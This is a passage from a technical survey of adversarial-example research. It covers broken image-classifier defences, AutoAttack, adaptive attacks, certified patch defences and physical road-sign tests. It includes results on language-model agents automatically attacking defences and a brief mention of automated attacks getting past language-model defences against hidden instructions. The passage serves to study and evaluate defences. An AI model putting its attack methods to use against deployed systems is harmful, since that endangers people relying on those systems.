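| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
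| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

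Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The group counts six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. The budgets differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Where a defence could also include adversarial training, the figure is for the defence without it.

Two of the seven cases need qualification. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input sits among its neighbours, and its creators told the group that they had not meant it as a defence. Defense-GAN replaces a picture with the closest one that a generative network can produce, and the group found adversarial examples that a perfect version would leave unchanged. The actual program searches imprecisely and sometimes removes the perturbation by accident, so the group's attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

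The group could not show that either kind of adversarial training was less robust than claimed. They note that the PGD version's creators had already checked for all the warning signs.

Faster attacks matter for testing because a defence can look strong merely by making attacks slow. Athalye and his co-authors argue that a test should not limit the attacker to a few thousand steps. If two networks have the same adversarial examples, but finding one takes one second on the first network and ten on the second, the second is no more robust than the first.

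### The four attacks in AutoAttack

By 2020, a careful tester had many attacks to choose from and many settings to get wrong. Croce and Hein responded with a fixed test that needs no tuning. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* combines four attacks under the name AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong labels
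- FAB, their own minimum-norm attack from 2019, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong labels
- Square Attack, the black-box random search, with 5,000 queries.

Testing a picture that resists all four attacks takes roughly 8,800 forward and backward passes. If every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set resisted them, the test would take about two and a half hours at the 10,000 passes a second assumed earlier.

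The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

> DLR = −(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Suppose the logits are 9 for the correct label, "hog", 4 for "wild boar" and 2 for "piggy bank". The DLR is −(9 − 4)/(9 − 2), or about −0.71. Multiplying every logit by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, gives −500/700, so the DLR stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either. The DLR is positive only when the network's prediction is wrong, so raising it pushes the network towards an error.

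The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the logit of the chosen label. In the denominator, it also subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits instead of the third-largest alone. Without this second change, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign when the attack targets the third-ranked label, so the ratio would stay at −1 and provide no gradient.

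Targeting each wrong label in turn can make an attack much stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with the ordinary DLR loss left 49.0% accuracy even with five restarts, while the targeted version left 37.3%.

### Scoring each picture by its worst case

AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four attacks fools the network on it. Take ten pictures that the network labels correctly, and suppose that each attack fools it on four of them:

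| Attack | Pictures fooled | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 60% |
| D | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| Any of the four | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

The lowest of the four attacks' separate scores is 60%. But at least one attack succeeds on half the pictures, so 50% is the better estimate. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended in 2018 that a picture be counted as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

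Results for four CIFAR-10 networks show where the combination helps. Mądry and colleagues trained the first with PGD. The other three come from Wang and Zhang, Atzmon and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues. All figures are accuracy in per cent, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | First reported |
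|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| Atzmon | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same accuracy, and the combination of attacks lowers it only slightly further. On Wang and Zhang's network, the choice of loss accounts for most of the drop from the reported accuracy, and the combination lowers it by another two points. Attacking with cross-entropy barely lowers the accuracy of Atzmon's network because nearly all the gradients round to zero, as they did under distillation. Croce and Hein confirmed this by dividing the logits by a constant, after which ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. On Xiao's network, a black-box attack is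 more effective than every gradient attack, which is one of the warning signs.

### How far the reported accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The figure dropped by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. One MNIST network went from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

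For randomised defences, the pair averaged 20 gradients at each step. All nine of their tests on these defences gave lower figures than the defenders had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

These results showed that several defences whose papers had reported record robustness were less robust than the PGD-trained network from 2017. The most robust networks mostly used variations of adversarial training.

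The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, always bringing accuracy to within 12 points of the best attack's result. On one network, the cross-entropy attack left 89 points more accuracy than the best attack did, so a test that relies on a single standard attack can greatly overstate robustness. On all nine MNIST networks, however, Square Attack did at least as well as any of the others.

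Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it in roughly this way, ranking networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack but accepting a lower figure from an attack built for a particular defence, as it did for MeanSparse.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

An attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Defenders rarely used them in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the defences' creators had already run adaptive tests on almost all of them.

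The thirteen defences are not a random sample, because the group picked them to illustrate different ideas. But the group chose them before attacking them and reported every result. The defenders accepted that the attacks worked, except in one case where they did not reply.

One of the thirteen defences was k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between flat steps, and its gradient describes only the step the picture is on. Xiao and colleagues intended this effect, but they also tested transferred examples, which they regarded as the strongest black-box attack. They reported 50.0% accuracy for a network that also had adversarial training.

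Tramèr's group first tried PGD with 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack found adversarial examples by chance. They then smoothed the loss by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. A network with adversarial training alone would have kept far more of its accuracy, so the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

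AutoAttack had reduced the accuracy of a network with the same defence to 18.5%. The comparison is only approximate, because the reported accuracies differ and so the two networks may differ too. It suggests that AutoAttack can show that a defence is bad and still overestimate the accuracy that remains. The adaptive attack also used the network about two million times per picture, more than 200 times AutoAttack's limit.

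### Fooling a detector as well as a classifier

Some defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than label them correctly, so a standard attack may be optimised for the wrong goal. *The Odds Are Odd*, another of the thirteen defences, adds random noise to a picture and checks how the logits change. The test is based on the expectation that noise disturbs an adversarial picture more than an ordinary one, and the paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255.

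PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so its examples have unusually high confidence. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops just across the boundary, so noise easily pushes its examples back. The detector can notice either oddity. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary picture from another class and perturbed the input until its logits matched those of that picture:

> minimise ‖z(x′) − z(picture from the other class)‖²

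This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When the group also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. The defenders had also averaged over the noise, but they used the usual PGD objective, which still produced the telltale confidence.

In the thirteen tests, many defenders had chosen a loss that could reach its best value without producing a successful attack, so a better optimiser would not have helped. Others reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit the new defence.

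Tramèr's group mostly made the attacks simpler. One defence ended by taking the logarithm of an exponential. Mathematically, this returns the original number, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. The group removed this step, and the defence failed. It needed no new tools to attack any of the thirteen defences, but no single approach would have worked on all of them, and the group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

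The defences that survive such testing have serious limitations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training becomes difficult with large models, gives little protection against kinds of perturbation not used in training, and lowers ordinary accuracy. Defences with proofs typically guarantee correct labels only for changes so small that a person could still miss larger ones, and they take a lot of computation.

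Stricter testing may also discourage people from working on defences. Zhang argues that a new attack is easier to publish than a defence that survives adaptive testing, and counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences in the bibliographies of 16 reviews of AI security. The count probably overstates the imbalance, because several of the reviews are about a particular kind of attack.

### Automating adaptive attacks

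Faster gradient computation doesn't reduce the work of designing a separate attack for every defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents built on large language models could do this work. An agent here is a program in which the model writes code, runs it and selects the next step.

The benchmark contains 75 defences. Twenty-four come from a Google self-study course, whose creators rewrote published defences to be easy to analyse. The other 51 are real research programs. To find them, the group searched more than 600,000 papers and chose 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of these would not run even after several hours of work. The 51 programs implement defences from the 46 papers whose code did run.

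The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures that stay within a fixed limit on the size of the change (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The group counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half the level without an attack, which is a looser standard than reducing accuracy to zero. The group warns that a successful attack doesn't show whether the original defence works, because the code tested may be a simplified version or use poor settings.

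General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The group then built an agent that worked through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic, got furthest on the real programs:

| Stage | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly on a picture | 31 |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

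More than half of the failures came before the agent had a gradient. In one later failure, an agent met an operation with no gradient and wrote a false one that returned the sum of the pixel values, which gave no useful direction for the attack. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agents could take steps but never worked out how to repair the gradients, which is the central skill in an adaptive attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

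The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) added results for a newer model and for several agents together.

| Agent | Teaching defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A test made only of exercises would not have shown most of this improvement. The best score on real defences rose from 21% to 37% between the March and July versions, although part of the rise comes from combining agents.

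The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the March tests. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. All these scores come from models available by mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of what later models can do.

In more recent work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attack programs, and the agents devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. They did much worse without the library. Adaptive testing has also overturned claims about language-model defences. In *AutoDojo* (2026), automated attacks got past four of five defences that had almost completely stopped a fixed set of hidden instructions.

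## Testing defences against physical attacks

Researchers tested most of the defences in the previous section against attacks that change every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal.

### Small pixel changes and patches

An attacker using a 32 × 32 pixel patch can change 3,072 colour values by any amount, but the patch covers only 2% of a 224 × 224 photograph. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can change all 150,528 values, but each by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 1/32 of the largest change possible in a patch. Since neither attack can make all the changes the other can, training a network against one doesn't necessarily prepare it for the other.

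Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, measured the mismatch on road signs. They trained a network on PGD examples, raising the perturbation budget in stages to 16/255, then added adversarial stickers to digital pictures of stop signs.

| Training | Accuracy, pixel changes of 8/255 | Accuracy, stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.7% | 25.0% |
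| Adversarial, up to 16/255 | 86.8% | 42.5% |

The first column covers all types of sign and the second covers only 40 stop signs, but this can't explain such a large difference between the two columns.

On images of faces, the same adversarial training sometimes made patches more effective. When a patch covered 5% of the image, the ordinary network was 80.7% accurate and the adversarially trained one 48.3%. When the patch covered 20%, the adversarially trained network did better, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 9.8% for the ordinary one.

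The reverse also happened with the ordinary face network, which kept that 80.7% accuracy under the smaller patch but got every picture wrong when PGD could change each value by up to 8/255. The pixel attack had an advantage, because it computed a new perturbation for each picture, whereas one patch had to work on many. Still, a patch defence that works by covering one square of the picture may not stop small pixel changes, because the perturbation remains everywhere else.

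Wu's group then trained networks on the kind of change a sticker makes. For each training picture, they moved a grey rectangle around to find where it raised the loss most, then ran PGD inside the rectangle at that position. The resulting network recognised 90.5% of the stickered stop signs, although its accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. On faces, a network trained with rectangles covering about a tenth of the picture was 81.2% accurate against patches covering about a fifth, but only 24.2% accurate against patches covering a quarter.

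### Two early defences that tried to remove the patch

Digital watermarking, a defence Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, uses the gradient of the loss to find the adversarial patch. Pixels in a patch strongly affect the network's output, so the defence finds dense areas of large gradients and masks them.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) instead relies on the sharp colour changes between neighbouring pixels in a patch. With g(x) for the local contrast at each pixel, the defence computes

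> x̂ = x · (1 − λ · g(x))

where λ sets the strength of the smoothing. If λ is 1 and the contrast at a pixel is 0.8, the pixel keeps a fifth of its value, while pixels in smooth areas barely change.

Both defences did well against attacks calculated without taking them into account. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) included the defence in the attack's gradient calculation. For smoothing, they computed the gradient through the smoothing step. For watermarking, they used BPDA, the approximation from the previous section. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for square patches of three sizes.

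| Defence | Attack | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient smoothing | Includes the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Includes the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These attacks could place the patch only in the corners of the picture, so an attacker free to choose the position might do even better.

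Chiang's group also found that, with watermarking, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower on unaltered pictures (45.3%) than on pictures with a patch (59.3%), as long as the attack ignored the defence. Watermarking always removes something, and when there is no patch, the most influential pixels belong to the object itself, so the defence damages the picture. Reporting only accuracy under attack would hide this damage.

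### Proofs from ranges of values

Chiang and colleagues next built what they describe as the first certified defence against patches. A certified defence can prove that no patch of a given size changes the label of a particular picture. Their method, interval bound propagation, calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. A pixel under the patch could have any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its exact value. If a unit computes 0.5a − 0.2b, where a is under the patch and b is outside it with a value of 0.6, the output must lie between −0.12 and 0.38.

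The method passes these ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is still above the highest possible logit for every other class, no patch in that position can cause an error. The defender repeats the calculation for every position, and a 5 × 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a 32 × 32 picture.

The ranges are usually wider than the values a real patch could produce, so the proof can fail even when no successful patch exists. Training the network to keep its ranges narrow helps but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best CIFAR-10 network classified only 47.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 30.3% against 5 × 5 patches. Chiang's group thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

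### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a proof of robustness without calculating anything inside the network. The defence covers different parts of the picture and compares the labels the classifier gives, so it works with any classifier.

The defender first chooses a set of masks such that at least one will hide the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 picture, the standard settings give a 6 × 6 grid of masks, each 64 × 64 pixels. The defence then works as follows:

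1. Apply each of the 36 masks in turn and record the network's label.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label and list the masks that gave a different one.
4. Keep one of the listed masks in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, return it. If it changes, try the next mask on the list.
5. If no mask on the list passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

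To certify a picture, the defender checks whether the network labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs. If every label is correct, no single patch of the assumed size can make the defence return a wrong label.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified picture, and let M be a mask that hides the patch. With M applied, the patched picture is identical to the original with M applied.

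- Step 2 can't return a wrong label, because the network gives the correct label when M is applied, so the 36 labels can't all be wrong.
- Step 4 can't return a wrong label either. One of the second masks is M, which hides the patch and restores the correct label, so a wrong label would change.
- If the most common label is wrong, M is on the list with the correct label. Every second mask leaves that label correct, so step 4 returns it before step 5 can return the wrong one.

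The proof holds even if the attacker knows the network, the masks and the whole procedure. No adaptive attack can reduce accuracy below the certified figure as long as the patch meets the proof's assumptions.

With a vision transformer on ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. Its certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the picture was 62.1%, while the best earlier defence reached 26.0%. Some uncertified pictures may also be safe, since a picture can fail the certification check even when no patch would succeed.

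### What the guarantee costs and assumes

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture. With fewer and larger masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped to 44.3% because larger masks hide more of the object. Xiang and colleagues suggest speeding it up by using several processors at once or checking only some frames of a video.

The defender also has to guess the size of the patch. The guarantee holds only if the patch is no larger than the guess, but a larger guess lowers certified accuracy. For a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, certified accuracy was 20.5%.

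The defence needs more masks to handle patches of other shapes or more than one patch. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% against one square covering 2%, but 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each. Certification is also much slower against two patches, because the defender has to check groups of four masks. With the same 36 masks, there would be 82,251 groups instead of 666 pairs.

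Because the proof covers every possible pattern, the defender doesn't have to predict how a printer or the light will change the patch's colours. But the proof holds only if nothing changes outside the patch. In a real photograph, blur and JPEG compression can spread the pattern past the patch's edges, and a bright sticker might change the camera's exposure for the whole scene. Assuming a larger patch would help with the spreading but not with the change in exposure.

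Certification needs the correct label and a picture without a patch, so it can estimate how safe a system is on average but can't confirm that a particular picture from a camera is safe. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify pictures that already contain a patch.

### Certified defences for road signs

A defence that does well on ImageNet may do poorly on road signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser with two ordinarily trained networks on 2,000 pictures of German signs. It certified only 1.7% of the pictures for one network and 4.8% for the other.

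The masks hid the part of the sign needed to identify it. To guard against a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 picture, the group used masks of 9 × 9 pixels. On the smaller network, a mask at the border caused an error about 3% of the time, while each of the four masks over the centre caused one 50–59% of the time. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once their digits are covered, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs for this network.

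Saxena's group therefore trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy on unaltered signs fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The next table shows accuracy under digital patches made to fool the undefended networks.

| Network | Ordinary training, no defence | Ordinary training, PatchCleanser | Mask training, PatchCleanser |
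|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 76.1% | 72.8% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Without the new training, adding the defence made the networks slightly worse. The group trained each network only once and didn't test printed stickers. An attack aimed at the defence could also lower the figures in this table, but not below the certified accuracy.

Smaller masks would hide less of each sign but take far more computation. Masks of 5 × 5 pixels, the size of the patch itself, would need 784 positions and 307,720 pairs. *CertMask* (2025) presents a method whose certification work grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, and reports better ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier defences. *CostCert*, the method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), certifies a model's top few predictions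 instead of its first. This guarantee is weaker and would be of limited use to a car that has to act on one label.

### REAP: patches on real photographs of signs

Most digital tests paste a patch onto a picture with simple changes in size and position. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built a more realistic benchmark from 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, they worked out how to tilt and stretch a patch to match the sign's position. They also estimated the sign's contrast α and brightness β, and recoloured each patch P as

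> αP + β

To check the method, they photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with simulated ones. Correcting for perspective placed the corners more accurately than shifting and scaling alone.

The group sorted the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, then used one patch per class to attack three object detectors, with full access to the models. For comparison, they also ran a simplified simulation in which they pasted a drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or mislabelled a sign it had detected without the patch. The first figure in each cell is the success rate in the simplified simulation, and the second is the rate on the real photographs.

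| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% → 39.2% | 88.6% → 38.9% | 56.9% → 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% → 56.1% | 91.1% → 52.8% | 72.6% → 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% → 82.0% | 100% → 86.1% | 96.4% → 83.5% |

The simplified simulation overestimated the attack's effectiveness in every case. It also poorly predicted which signs were easiest to attack, so researchers can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

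Lighting affected the results more than geometry did. When the group left out the recolouring, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. A patch pasted at full brightness onto a sign in the shade has more contrast than a printed patch could have there.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. Their results support this for small patches, but the largest ones still succeeded at least 82% of the time. These large patches are easy to notice and are about the size that earlier physical studies used.

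Adversarial training with patches worked well against small patches, which then succeeded at most 12.7% of the time. The largest patches still succeeded 53.6% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 64.3% on YOLOF, but only 4.3% on DINO. The DINO result looks suspicious, because in the benchmark's 100-class version the trained detector missed 9.4% of signs without a patch and only 1.8% with a small one. The group suspected that the detector had overfitted to the patches, much as watermarking did better when there was a patch to remove. They also tried patches made for individual signs and patches transferred from other models, but small patches still succeeded at most 2.7% of the time. Even so, they called for more research before anyone relies on the defence.

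### What a physical test should report

REAP uses single photographs, so it can't show how an attack would work on a moving camera. That still takes a physical test, and most have been small. One example is the test in which stop-sign stickers fooled a classifier from all 15 positions. Even if the 15 photographs were independent, an attack with a true success rate as low as 82% would succeed 15 times out of 15 about one time in twenty. The photographs also showed the same stickers on the same sign, so they give little evidence of how well a second print would work. A sound test repeats each condition, uses several prints and includes every run in the results.

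A test also needs printed controls. One is the unaltered object, photographed under the same conditions, which shows whether the system would have failed anyway, as YOLO often did in the 2017 tests of printed stop signs. The other is a plain or random pattern of the same size, which separates the effect of the adversarial pattern from that of covering part of the object. The controls also show how often a defence damages ordinary pictures or raises false alarms.

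An evaluation should report results separately for each distance, angle and kind of light, because an average can hide a range at which the attack always works. It should cover the distances at which the system has to make its decision and use more than one camera. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that many apparent improvements disappear when the camera, the scale or the object carrying the pattern changes.

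Guo and colleagues list the usual measures for attacks on detectors, such as the drop in average precision and the share of objects the detector no longer finds. Neither measures how long a failure lasts, so testers should also report the largest number of consecutive frames in which the detector misses the object.

If the product has several sensors, the test should include all of them. Dela Cruz's group suggest that a defence could treat disagreement between a visible and a thermal camera as a warning, and look for sudden breaks in a person's track. An attacker who knows about these checks may try to pass them, so the test has to include attacks designed to beat the complete defence.

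Printing a new pattern for every adaptive attack would be slow. Wu and colleagues argue that digital tests can replace much of the physical testing, because a digital attacker doesn't have to cope with printing or changing viewpoints. A defence that resists digital patches should then do at least as well against printed ones. Their argument is reasonable if the digital attacker can do everything a physical attacker could, but a test limited to one square patch wouldn't cover glare, a second sticker or a pattern on the background.

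The last measurement is system-level success, such as whether a car brakes, warns the driver or carries on.

### How serious is the practical risk?

The argument that the risk is small is based on how rarely attacks have worked under realistic conditions. In the tests on commercial cars, hiding attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations. Small patches mostly failed on REAP, and large ones are easy to see. It is also easier to cover a sign than to carry out an adversarial attack on it.

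One counterargument is that an attacker doesn't need a high average success rate. The two successful combinations worked in every run, and an attacker could rent the same model of car, test patterns in private and use only one that works. If each pattern had an independent 6.67% chance of being reliable, trying ten would give about a 50% chance of finding at least one. But both successes involved the stop-sign function of one car, so the chances aren't independent, and an attacker might find a working pattern quickly for that model and never find one for the others.

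In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that errors in perception spread to a machine's planning and actions and grow on the way. This isn't always true, because spatial memorisation can make a car ignore some errors and prolong others, depending on the product's design and the attacker's goal.

The average success rate better indicates how well a randomly chosen car would withstand a published attack, and on present evidence most would withstand it well. It is a poor guide for the maker of a vulnerable model, because every car running the same software may share the weakness and an attacker can reuse the pattern with no extra effort. The maker needs to know the success rate of the best attack on its own product, which outsiders have rarely measured.
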